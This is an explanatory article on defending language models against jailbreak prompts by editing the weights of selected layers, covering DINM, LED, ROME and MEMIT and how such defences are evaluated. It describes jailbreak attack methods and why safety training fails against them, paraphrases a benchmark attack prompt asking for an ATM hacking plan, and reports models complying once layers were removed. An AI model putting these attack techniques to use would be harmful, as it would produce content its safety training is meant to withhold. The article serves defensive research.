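# Layer-targeted weight editing as a defense against jailbreak prompts

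## What was known by early 2024 about jailbreaks, refusal and weight editing

Layer-targeted weight editing is a way to defend a large language model against jailbreak prompts, which get the model to answer harmful requests it would refuse if asked plainly. The defender looks for the layers where refusal happens or breaks down, then changes the weights of only a few of them. These methods date from March 2024 and drew on research into why safety training fails and on a technique for rewriting single facts in a model's weights. Most published tests used models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters, mainly Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are small and old by current standards.

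### Layers, hidden states and reading them early

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part, a small feed-forward network that works on one token's vector at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the whole stack as a series of additions: neither part replaces the vector, each adds something to it. The hidden state is the running sum as it leaves a layer. For token $t$ and layer $l$,

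$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}, \qquad m_t^{l} = W_{\text{out}}^{l}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{in}}^{l}\,\gamma(h_t^{l-1}+a_t^{l})\right)$$

where $a$ is the attention part's contribution and $m$ the MLP's, $\gamma$ is a normalization and $\sigma$ a simple nonlinear function. The matrix to remember is $W_{\text{out}}$, the last thing the MLP applies before its result joins the sum. Factual editing works on that matrix, and so do some of the jailbreak defenses.

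After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

All hidden states have the same length, so nothing stops a researcher from applying the output matrix halfway up the stack:

$$p^{l} = \text{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(h^{l})\right)$$

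The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, shows what a model would output if the layers after a given point added nothing. Researchers can use it to check whether an intermediate layer still ranks a refusal word highly even though the finished answer complies with a jailbreak prompt. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) use such readings to choose layers.

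Claims based on the logit lens deserve more credit when they concern late layers than when they concern early ones. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word in more than half the layers was often just the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, its output distribution differed from the model's real one by a large 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Their tuned lens addresses this by training a small correction for each layer before decoding. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses the plain logit lens more cautiously, applying it only to the last ten layers and treating the result as a sign of what can be decoded there, without claiming that the layer causes the output.

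### How models learn to refuse, and why rewording gets past it

A model fresh from pretraining continues any text, harmful or not. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, selected dataset. Part of that data trains it to follow instructions, and part trains it to decline harmful ones, through example refusals or human preferences between answers. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency spread across some part of the weights, not the work of a separate module that checks requests.

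*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard account of why safety training fails against jailbreaks. It proposes two mechanisms, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Objectives compete because training rewards the model for fluent continuation, for obeying instructions and for safety, and an attacker can write a prompt so that refusing would score badly on the first two. Generalization is mismatched because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

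Wei and colleagues tested the two mechanisms by building attacks that exploit them. Against 2023 models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the attacks succeeded on over 96% of the test prompts, including all 32 in a set adapted from the developers' own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior before release). This is decent evidence for the mechanisms, though it doesn't show what happens inside the network when an attack succeeds. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from the two mechanisms and attributes the second to safety training on limited data, which leaves the model overfitted to the patterns it has seen. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) more cautiously treats them as a prominent hypothesis and considers the specific reasons for failure insufficiently understood.

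A model's harmful capability may survive safety training, with refusal added on top of it. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was motivated by a finding by Lee and colleagues that DPO, a common form of preference training, merely suppressed the activations of the parameters behind toxic text and left those parameters in place. If that is right, a defender might do better by editing those parameters directly.

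### The attacks in the tests

Five attacks recur in the tests of these defenses.

- GCG uses the model's gradients to optimize a string of tokens that it adds to the request, and AutoDAN also searches automatically for an effective wrapping.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt over several rounds in light of the target's replies.
- GPTFuzzer starts from jailbreak templates that people wrote and has a model vary them.
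- DeepInception places the request inside nested layers of fiction.

No single jailbreak attack is representative of the rest. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. Every attack did poorly against at least one model, and every model did poorly against at least one attack. Within six model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found no correlation between size and robustness. This gives some support for testing on 7-billion-parameter models, but it concerns how easily attacks succeed, not whether an edit that works in a small model would also work in a large one.

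A test of a defense depends as much on when the attack prompts were made as on which attack produced them. A fixed attack set consists of prompts made without regard to the defense, often against the undefended model. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the defended model itself, which makes it the harder test. The computing time needed to generate prompts pushes researchers toward fixed sets. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GCG needs about 20 minutes on a data-center GPU to produce one prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model.

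### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer according to a stated judge. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for $N$ prompts $x_i$ that aim at a behavior $y$, as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for the defender. Some papers, Wang and colleagues' among them, report the complement instead, the share of safe answers.

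The result depends on the choice of $c$. A keyword match is free and instant. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), for instance, counts an answer as a jailbreak if it has at least 10 characters, contains none of 30 refusal phrases and doesn't begin with a block or error message from the provider. Such a rule can miss a jailbreak when the model apologizes and then complies, and it can count a refusal as a jailbreak when the model declines in words that are not on the list. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, give an example of the second error. A model asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent wrote a safety warning instead, and the phrase matcher recorded a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how many tokens the model generates can also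 change a keyword-based ASR by up to 30%.

A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labeled answers solely to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded. HarmBench's is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if the result, such as a piece of malicious code, would not work. Wang and colleagues trained their own classifier and reported an accuracy of about 97%.

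The remaining option is to ask a general-purpose model whether the answer fulfills the request. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the makers of JailbreakBench, another benchmark, compared candidate judges with human labels on 200 prompts and responses. They chose Llama-3-70B, which judged about as well as GPT-4 and rarely mistook a harmless answer for a harmful one. Weaker judges can be very inaccurate. Davis and colleagues gave the same judging instructions to three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, changing nothing else, and the reported ASR of one attack, a descendant of GCG, ranged from 6% to 88%.

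Attack success rates from different papers can't be compared without checking which judge each paper used. The meaningful comparison is between a defended model and its undefended original, on the same prompts and under the same judge. Even then, a defense that changes the style of answers could cause a keyword-matching judge to misclassify them.

### What a defense can cost

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so papers also need to report over-refusal and utility, which are easy to confuse. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Mazeika and colleagues excluded requests to write encryption functions from their benchmark because security developers and ransomware authors both need such code; a clumsy defense would refuse the developers too. Utility is how well the model still does ordinary tasks. Zhao and colleagues measure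 it with MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, and a similar benchmark, Just-Eval, while Wang and colleagues use trivia questions, summarization and a measure of fluency. Ordinary tasks seldom sound dangerous, so a model could keep its MT-Bench score and still over-refuse badly.

The natural alternative to editing is more fine-tuning. LoRA, a form that takes less compute, freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank update to them. A weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few entries. Zhao and colleagues ran LoRA on the same data as their layer edits. This is a useful control because it helps to separate the benefit of choosing layers from the benefit of training on more refusals. Adversarial fine-tuning trains on attacks, or on perturbed hidden states, that the trainer keeps generating against the model as it changes.

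Weight editing is closer to fine-tuning than its name suggests. Both Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues change weights by following a training loss, as any fine-tuning does. Their methods differ from ordinary fine-tuning in that they first search for the weights worth changing.

### Locate, then edit

That search comes from research on how models store facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". Its method for finding where a model stores a fact, causal tracing, runs the model three times.

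1. In a clean run the model reads a prompt about the Space Needle and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In a corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the last run the noise stays, but they put back one saved hidden state at one token and one layer. The more of the lost probability returns, the more that state matters to recalling the fact.

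Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the peak effect was 6.6 points for MLP contributions and 1.6 for attention, which suggested that middle-layer MLPs store the facts.

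The edit, which they named ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats $W_{\text{out}}$ in one such layer as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key $k_*$ is what the MLP computes internally when it reaches the end of the subject's name. For the value $v_*$ they search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris". The new matrix $\hat W$ then has to satisfy

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

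with $K$ and $V$ standing for the keys and values already in the memory. In words: store the new pair exactly and disturb the old ones as little as possible. The solution is the old matrix plus a matrix of rank one.

ROME writes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), writes thousands together and spreads the change over a range of MLP layers (3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J). It uses a least-squares update that balances new associations against old ones. After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% when the question was paraphrased. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, accuracy fell to 21.0% on the edited facts and 0.9% on the unrelated ones. *Generalizable Model Editing Could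 Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still treats MEMIT as the representative method of its kind.

The MEMIT paper evaluated not only whether an edit took effect, but also whether it carried over to rephrased questions (generalization), left neighboring facts unchanged (specificity) and kept the text readable (fluency). A refusal edit likewise has to hold for attacks the editor never saw, leave responses to harmless requests unchanged and keep the model's text readable.

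*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that ROME and MEMIT both increasingly damaged other facts as edits were made one after another, although MEMIT forgot almost three times fewer of its earlier edits than ROME did. A few months later, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) argued that ROME changes little more than an association between particular tokens, because edits often failed to carry over to synonyms or to the same fact stated in reverse. This objection matters more for safety than for factual edits, because jailbreaks are rewordings and an edit tied to exact words would miss them.

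The most basic obstacle is finding where to edit. Causal tracing requires specific tokens to corrupt and a specific answer to track. A fact supplies both: one can add noise to "Space Needle" and track the probability of "Seattle". A jailbreak prompt may run to many sentences with no clear subject, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the harm in the answer lies in its overall meaning, not in any particular word. The edit must also produce refusals across an open-ended range of requests, whereas a factual edit swaps one object for another. Deleting the harmful knowledge outright looked unpromising too. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that editing fails to erase everything and leaves many routes to the supposedly removed information.

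## March 2024: editing one layer from a single example (DINM)

In March 2024 Wang and colleagues proposed DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring). A jailbreak prompt has no clear subject to trace, so DINM picks a layer by comparing two whole answers to the same attack. It then changes one matrix in that layer, and it needs only one example. Wang and colleagues were motivated by the claim that preference training leaves harmful weights in place and teaches the model to bypass them. If so, a defender should edit the weights themselves.

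### The claim that preference training bypasses harmful weights

The claim comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, who studied what DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) does to GPT2-medium. DPO trains on pairs of answers to a prompt $x$, one preferred ($y_+$) and one rejected ($y_-$), with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right]\right)$$

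Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the original model.

To see what "steering around" means, it helps to write an MLP's output as a weighted sum:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i s_i\,v_i, \qquad s_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x)$$

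In this formula, $x$ is the vector entering the MLP and $\phi$ is the MLP's nonlinear function. Each value vector $v_i$ is a column of $W_{\text{out}}$ and makes certain words more likely. Its strength $s_i$ depends on how well $x$ matches a key $k_i$. If some $v_i$ promotes harmful text, training can change $v_i$, or it can bypass $v_i$ by leaving it unchanged and keeping $s_i$ small.

Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to tell toxic comments from ordinary ones. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. DPO on 24,576 pairs of texts cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights, including the toxic value vectors, barely changed (their cosine similarity with the originals stayed above 0.99), but the toxic vectors' activations fell. When the researchers multiplied seven of the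 matching keys by ten, toxicity rose back to 0.458.

That last step is persuasive because it undid the training without teaching the model anything new. Lee and colleagues then asked whether one could eliminate such regions instead of bypassing them, and what would happen if one updated only those weights. DINM is close to that experiment.

Their evidence gave only weak support for conclusions about jailbreaks, though. They tested GPT2-medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, and the toxicity they measured was mostly swearing and insults. A jailbroken model can produce harmful text without either, such as a polite guide to robbing a cash machine.

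### How DINM picks a layer and edits it

DINM starts from an attack prompt $X$ with two answers to it, one safe and one unsafe. The model reads the prompt with each answer in turn, and the method compares the hidden states layer by layer. It selects the layer where they lie farthest apart:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\ \lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert_2$$

This is DINM's toxic layer. DINM edits only this layer's second MLP matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, and freezes every other weight in the model. In Llama-2-7B, the matrix holds about 45 million weights, less than 1% of the model.

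A few steps of gradient descent then adjust the matrix. Writing $P_{W}$ for the original model, $P_{W^t}$ for the model after $t$ steps, $S$ for a fixed safety sentence and $q$ for a harmless question, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_e + \mathcal{L}_c$$

$$\mathcal{L}_e = -\log P_{W^t}\big(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid [X; S]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_c = \text{KL}\big(P_{W^t}(\cdot \mid q)\,\Vert\,P_{W}(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

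The term $\mathcal{L}_e$ makes the safe answer more likely. The term $\mathcal{L}_c$ keeps the model's behavior on the harmless question close to the original, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The layer search only measures how differently the model represents two answers at each layer, whereas causal tracing tested whether a hidden state affected the answer. A large distance may not reflect harmfulness, because the answers also differ in length, tone and vocabulary. Raw distance may also favor late layers whatever the answers contain, because the hidden state is a running sum that tends to grow from layer to layer. Still, in Wang and colleagues' controls, editing randomly chosen layers protected the models less well than editing the layer the search selected.

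The loss has no term that directly lowers the probability of the unsafe answer. DINM uses that answer to help choose the layer, but not in training. If the edit removes harmful content, it does so as a side effect of making one refusal more likely.

### SafeEdit and its four kinds of generalization

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, SafeEdit, to test DINM. It combines 540 harmful questions, covering nine categories of unsafe content, with 48 attack prompts. GPT-4 wrote the questions and the safe answers, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the unsafe answers. One such attack tells the model to be a happy assistant, asks for a step-by-step plan to hack an ATM, and ends with the cheerful opening words of a compliant reply.

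The simplest score, defense success, is the share of safe answers to the very attacks used for the edits. A high value proves little, since the model has just trained on that attack and its refusal. The benchmark therefore has four measures of generalization, which change the input in different ways:

- the harmful question alone, without the attack prompt
- the same question inside a different attack prompt
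- a different question inside the same attack prompt
- a different question inside a different attack prompt

Each figure is the share of answers that Wang and colleagues' own classifier labeled safe, so higher is better. SafeEdit is a fixed set of attacks.

The SafeEdit evaluation applies each edit to a fresh copy of the original model, tests the copy and then resets it, so a SafeEdit score is an average over many separately edited models. This is a fair way to compare editing methods, but a developer would ship a single model.

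### What one edit achieved

DINM raised the average of the four generalization measures from 43.51% to 86.74% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47.30% to 96.84% for Mistral-7B, both 2023 models. These are large gains for an edit made from one example.

*Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the separate measures for Llama-2-7B-Chat in a table. It also reports tests of DINM on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, another 2023 model.

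| Share of safe answers (%) | Llama-2-7B-Chat, original | Llama-2-7B-Chat, DINM | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, original | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, DINM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack used for the edit | 44.44 | 96.02 | 8.44 | 81.33 |
| Question alone | 84.30 | 95.58 | 38.89 | 83.26 |
| Same question, different attack prompt | 22.00 | 77.28 | 18.48 | 81.41 |
| Different question, same attack prompt | 46.59 | 96.55 | 7.33 | 49.26 |
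| Different question, different attack prompt | 21.15 | 77.54 | 17.82 | 81.85 |
| Average of the last four | 43.51 | 86.74 | 20.63 | 73.95 |

Lu and colleagues' Llama-2 averages match those of Wang and colleagues to two decimal places. Lu and colleagues probably reused the earlier figures, so the match shouldn't count as an independent replication.

Llama-2-7B-Chat already refused 84% of the plain questions, so that part of the average score had little room to improve. DINM more than tripled the share of safe answers on the measures that use an unfamiliar attack prompt, which are the closest to a real attack. More than a fifth of those answers were still unsafe, even though nobody had adapted the prompts to the edit.

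Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 ended at 73.95%, well below the 96.84% that Wang and colleagues reported for their Mistral. But it also started far lower, and its gain was about the same, 53 points compared with 50. Its lowest score, 49.26%, was for new questions inside the attack prompt it had just trained on. This is odd, because if the edit had neutralized the attack prompt, these questions should have been among the easier cases.

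The results for FT-L, a simpler baseline, show why the generalization measures are useful. FT-L fine-tunes weights in one layer without searching for harmful regions. On the same Mistral model, it scored 81.61% on the attacks it was trained on, as good as DINM, but only 19.75% on the four-measure average, slightly below the undefended model. Lu and colleagues also tested DINM on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. The average rose from 32.97% to 99.40%, but the edited model's answers to harmless requests hardly resembled the original's.

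Readers of the original paper will meet another figure for Mistral-7B, 96.55%, in the ablation table, where Wang and colleagues remove parts of the method to see what each contributes. It averages five measures, the four above plus defense success, so it doesn't conflict with the 96.84%. (That the same number turns up in the Llama-2 column here is a coincidence.)

### How much the added sentence contributes

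DINM appends its safety sentence to every query, so its headline scores reflect both the edit and the sentence. Wang and colleagues tested each alone on Mistral-7B, where the sentence scored 71.64% and the edit scored 80.33%.

The edit clearly has an effect on its own. But the fair comparison for the full method is with an unedited Mistral that also gets the sentence, and against that model the edit adds about 25 points, half of the headline gain. The other half comes from the sentence, which anyone can add without editing the model. For a model with downloadable weights, the 80.33% scored without the sentence is more relevant, because whoever runs the model can leave the sentence out.

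Lu and colleagues saw a similar dependence in ToxEdit, their successor to DINM. ToxEdit puts a safety prompt before the query, and removing that prompt lowered its generalization average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 98.55% to 88.39%.

### The comparison with SFT and DPO

Wang and colleagues also compared DINM with the two usual ways to train refusal, DPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model directly on example answers. Both need a dataset, while DINM needs only one example. Both also made accuracy collapse on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions used to check general ability. DINM did far less damage. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it lowered question-answering accuracy from 55.15% to 53.37% and the summarization score from 22.29 to 20.22.

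This is good evidence that a small edit can spare ordinary knowledge, but weaker evidence against fine-tuning, because DPO doesn't normally cause such a collapse. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a score for how well GPT2-medium continued Wikipedia sentences rose only from 0.193 to 0.195. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same score went from 0.221 to 0.223 for Mistral-7B after DPO, with a modest rise in perplexity (how badly a model predicts ordinary text). Continuing a Wikipedia sentence is a different task from answering trivia, and these runs trained against toxic text, not jailbreaks. Even so, the likelier explanation for the TriviaQA result is that the particular SFT and DPO runs changed the models too much, perhaps to the point of refusing trivia questions. A comparison with carefully tuned runs could give quite different results.

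### Does DINM erase what DPO bypasses?

Like Lee and colleagues, Wang and colleagues used a toxicity probe to examine their edited models. The probe's reading for the edited region fell by 2.72%. They hypothesize that DINM reduces the toxicity of the weights, while DPO only routes activity away from them.

The probe's measure fell by only 2.72%, while behavior changed by 40 or 50 percentage points. This mismatch doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a probe's scale needn't be proportional to behavior. But if nearly all of what the probe detects is still there, something else is probably producing most of the refusals. The training loss suggests what that might be, since training that only rewards the safe answer can succeed by adding a push toward refusal on top of whatever harmful content the matrix already held.

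DINM changes nothing in the model before the edited matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, so for the same text every strength $s_i$ at the edited layer stays exactly the same. This would be true of any edit to $W_{\text{out}}$ alone, so it doesn't show whether DINM erased anything.

Later work has also weakened the premise that DPO works mainly by silencing toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took each model before DPO and set only its 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% or less in the other two. The rest came from slight shifts across all the MLP neurons. Roughly half moved toward toxicity and half away from it, with a small net reduction. When they patched four large groups of neurons, including many that oppose toxicity, they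 matched or beat DPO in Mistral and GPT-2 and came close in the others.

So Lee and colleagues were right that DPO barely changes the weights, but their explanation of how it works was incomplete. This casts doubt on DINM's reasoning more than on its results. If toxicity isn't confined to a few neurons, there may be no compact harmful region for an editor to remove, and a single matrix in one layer would hold only part of the toxicity.

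Research on factual editing gives further reason for doubt. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) examined facts edited with ROME and MEMIT. Switching off a small part of the edited weights, typically under 10%, reversed more than 70% of edits that had not been used to choose that part. The edits had overridden the old facts without erasing them. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) brought back old facts through prompts alone. An edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer about who the US president was, but reverted to the old one when the prompt first asked whether Joe Biden held the office. Neither paper tested DINM, which trains its matrix differently, but the results are still worrying because a jailbreak is also a prompt that brings back suppressed behavior.

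*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It applied DINM to six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, editing them in English and then attacking them in eight other languages. If an edit had removed a harmful capability, translating the attack shouldn't bring it back. For most of the models the protection transferred poorly, with Qwen2-7B the main exception. This is what one would expect if the edit had mainly taught the models to refuse harmful prompts in English, but it isn't conclusive, since a model might store some harmful content separately for each language.

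Dong and colleagues also applied ten edits in a row to the same model without resetting it, and tested it against all ten attacks after each edit. Only Llama-2-7B improved steadily. On Ministral-8B, the edits interfered with each other and unsafe answers increased, and even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. Several of the other models began to produce repetitive text, which a safety classifier can mistake for a safe answer. If one DINM edit leaves a model vulnerable to some attacks, a defender therefore can't count on more edits to fix it.

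SafeEdit scores can't show whether an edit erases the mechanism behind harmful answers or bypasses it. ToxEdit keeps the original $W_{\text{out}}$ and trains an edited copy. A classifier uses the hidden state to route suspicious prompts through the copy and all others through the original. This is a bypass by design, since the original weights remain unchanged, yet Lu and colleagues report generalization averages of about 98% or higher on all three of their models. A better check would be to amplify the suspected weights in the edited model and see whether the harmful answers return, as Lee and colleagues did with DPO.

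## May 2024: how Layer-specific Editing (LED) finds and changes layers

In May 2024, two months after DINM appeared, Zhao and colleagues proposed Layer-specific Editing (LED). DINM edits the layer it identifies as toxic. LED also looks for toxic layers, but it trains earlier layers instead, until the hidden states at the toxic layers decode to a refusal.

LED runs two searches before training starts. The first removes layers to find which ones the model needs to refuse. The second examines hidden states during successful jailbreaks to find the layers where the harmful answer becomes visible.

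### Step 1: removing layers until the model answers

The removal search starts with a plain harmful request that the model refuses. LED then cuts out a run of consecutive layers. For a model $f$ with $L$ layers,

$$f_{l,n} = P(f, l, n), \qquad 1 \le l \le L, \quad 0 \le n \le \min(L/2,\ L-l)$$

where $P$ removes layers $l$ through $l+n$. The remaining layers keep their weights, and the hidden state from below the gap goes straight into the first layer above it. Layer 0 always stays, because Zhao and colleagues consider the start of the network too important to remove. They also limit a run to about half the layers, so that the shortened model can still produce meaningful text.

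When the shortened model gives a harmful answer, each removed layer gets one count. The $k$ layers with the highest counts over all requests are the safety layers. For example, Llama-2-7B refused to explain how to sell organs on the black market, but without layers 3 to 5 it began its reply with "Sure" and complied, so each of those three layers would gain one count.

Zhao and colleagues ran the test on 100 random requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. They used four models from 2023: Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot. Removing the safety layers raised the ASR for plain requests in all four. The safety layers were mostly early in each network, and almost none were late. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones mainly in their early layers.

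The paper describes the counting rule in two ways, which could favor different layers. According to the main text, the search stops once an answer is harmful. If that ends the whole search for a request, the rule favors early layers, because the search begins at layer 1 and might never reach the later ones. The pseudocode has no such stop and tries every run, which gives middle layers more chances to be counted because they belong to more runs. In a 32-layer model, layer 4 belongs to 62 possible runs and layer 16 to about 150.

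The published examples fit the pseudocode better. For one request, about siphoning gas, they list two successful removals from Llama-2-7B, layers 3 to 5 and layers 7 to 11, so the search evidently continued after the first success. The early peak is therefore probably not caused by the search order.

Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B sometimes answer plain harmful requests even with all their layers in place, so Zhao and colleagues added a message telling the model to be safe and avoid harmful content. For these two models, the test may therefore partly show which layers the model needs to follow that message, not just where safety training put the refusal.

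### What removing a layer can prove

A model with some early layers removed may answer a harmful request because it can no longer refuse, or because it no longer understands the request well enough to recognize it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that some early layers are also crucial for understanding the prompt.

The layer-removal test is useful only if models can still work with layers missing, and several studies show that they can. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighboring ones in several models, which kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. When Belrose and colleagues deleted single layers, only the loss of the first one seriously hurt performance, which supports LED's decision to keep layer 0. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) found that Llama-2-7B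 can lose at least a few middle layers without catastrophic failure.

But LED removes runs of consecutive layers, often three to seven at a time, and many come from the part of the network where removal is most likely to damage comprehension. Lad and colleagues hypothesize that the first stage of processing combines neighboring tokens into representations that reflect their context. Recognizing harm often depends on this step. A model that can't connect "bath" to "bomb" can't identify a question about bath bombs as harmless, and it could also miss a harmful meaning spread over several words.

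The sample outputs show that removing just one more layer can make a model lose comprehension as well as refusal. Without layers 3 to 5, Llama-2-7B agreed to write a racist joke and wrote one. Without layers 3 to 6, it also agreed, but then asked why the user had decided to generate a joke about a racist.

GPT-4 filtered out much of the nonsense. For example, when Vicuna-7B answered a question about hiding a corpse with repeated instructions to explain "the concept of the bomb", GPT-4 rejected the answer. But some of its other verdicts look wrong. Without layers 7 to 11, Llama-2-7B answered the siphoning request by suggesting a trip to a gas station to fill up, and GPT-4 counted this as a successful jailbreak. It also counted as a jailbreak an answer from Llama-2-13B that gave advice on laundering money when the question was about hiding a corpse. (The same text appears as the answer to another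 request, so this may be a copying error in the paper.) Counting such answers as jailbreaks leads to labeling layers as safety layers when removing them has mostly damaged the model's comprehension.

A good removal test should turn refusals into coherent harmful answers without doing similar damage to answers to harmless requests. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) applies this standard to its own experiments, and broad removal of attention layers failed it on the model tested. Zhao and colleagues ran their removal test only on harmful requests. Asking the shortened models ordinary questions would have been a simple control. If Llama-2-7B without layers 3 to 5 could still explain how to change a tire, there would be much better evidence that removing those layers specifically affects refusal.

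Removing a layer also shows only that the model depends on it, not that refusal resides there. The opposite test uses two models that share an architecture but differ in safety training. It puts weights from the aligned model into the unaligned one to see whether the unaligned model starts to refuse. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), which studies two such pairs with 28 and 32 layers, attributes refusal to MLPs and to blocks in the middle of the network. Those models differ from the four that Zhao and colleagues studied, so both results can be right. Still, the removal test is decent evidence that refusal breaks easily without early layers, but only weak evidence that the model evaluates requests in those layers.

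LED may not depend on the stronger claim, because a defense only requires that changing the early layers has a large effect on refusal. Zhao and colleagues' editing tests support this more directly, since editing layer 4 of Mistral-7B protected it far better than editing layer 26.

### Step 2: scoring layers during a jailbreak

The second search uses jailbreak prompts that already work. At each layer $l$, LED applies the logit lens to the hidden state $h_l$, which gives a value $v_l$ for every token in the vocabulary. It then compares the value of a "toxic token" from the model's harmful answer, such as "Sure", with the value of the layer's top token:

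$$T(h_l) = \frac{v_l(t_{\text{toxic}})}{\max_t v_l(t)}$$

A layer whose top token is the toxic one scores 1. Dividing by the top value makes scores comparable between layers that strongly favor one token and layers that spread their probability over many. LED averages each layer's score over many jailbreak prompts and treats the layer as toxic if the average exceeds 0.5. Zhao and colleagues generated 500 jailbreak prompts for this.

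In their example, a layer gives "Sorry" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and the model's final answer begins with "Sure". The score is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. Whether the layer counts as toxic depends on the other prompts. Suppose there is just one more, with invented values:

| Second prompt at the same layer | Its score | Average with 0.67 | Toxic layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" 0.8, "Sure" 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.46 | No |
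| "Sorry" 0.7, "Sure" 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.55 | Yes |

The layer in the second row is toxic even though it ranks "Sorry" above the toxic token on both prompts. To be toxic in LED's sense, a layer only has to rank the toxic token fairly close to the top.

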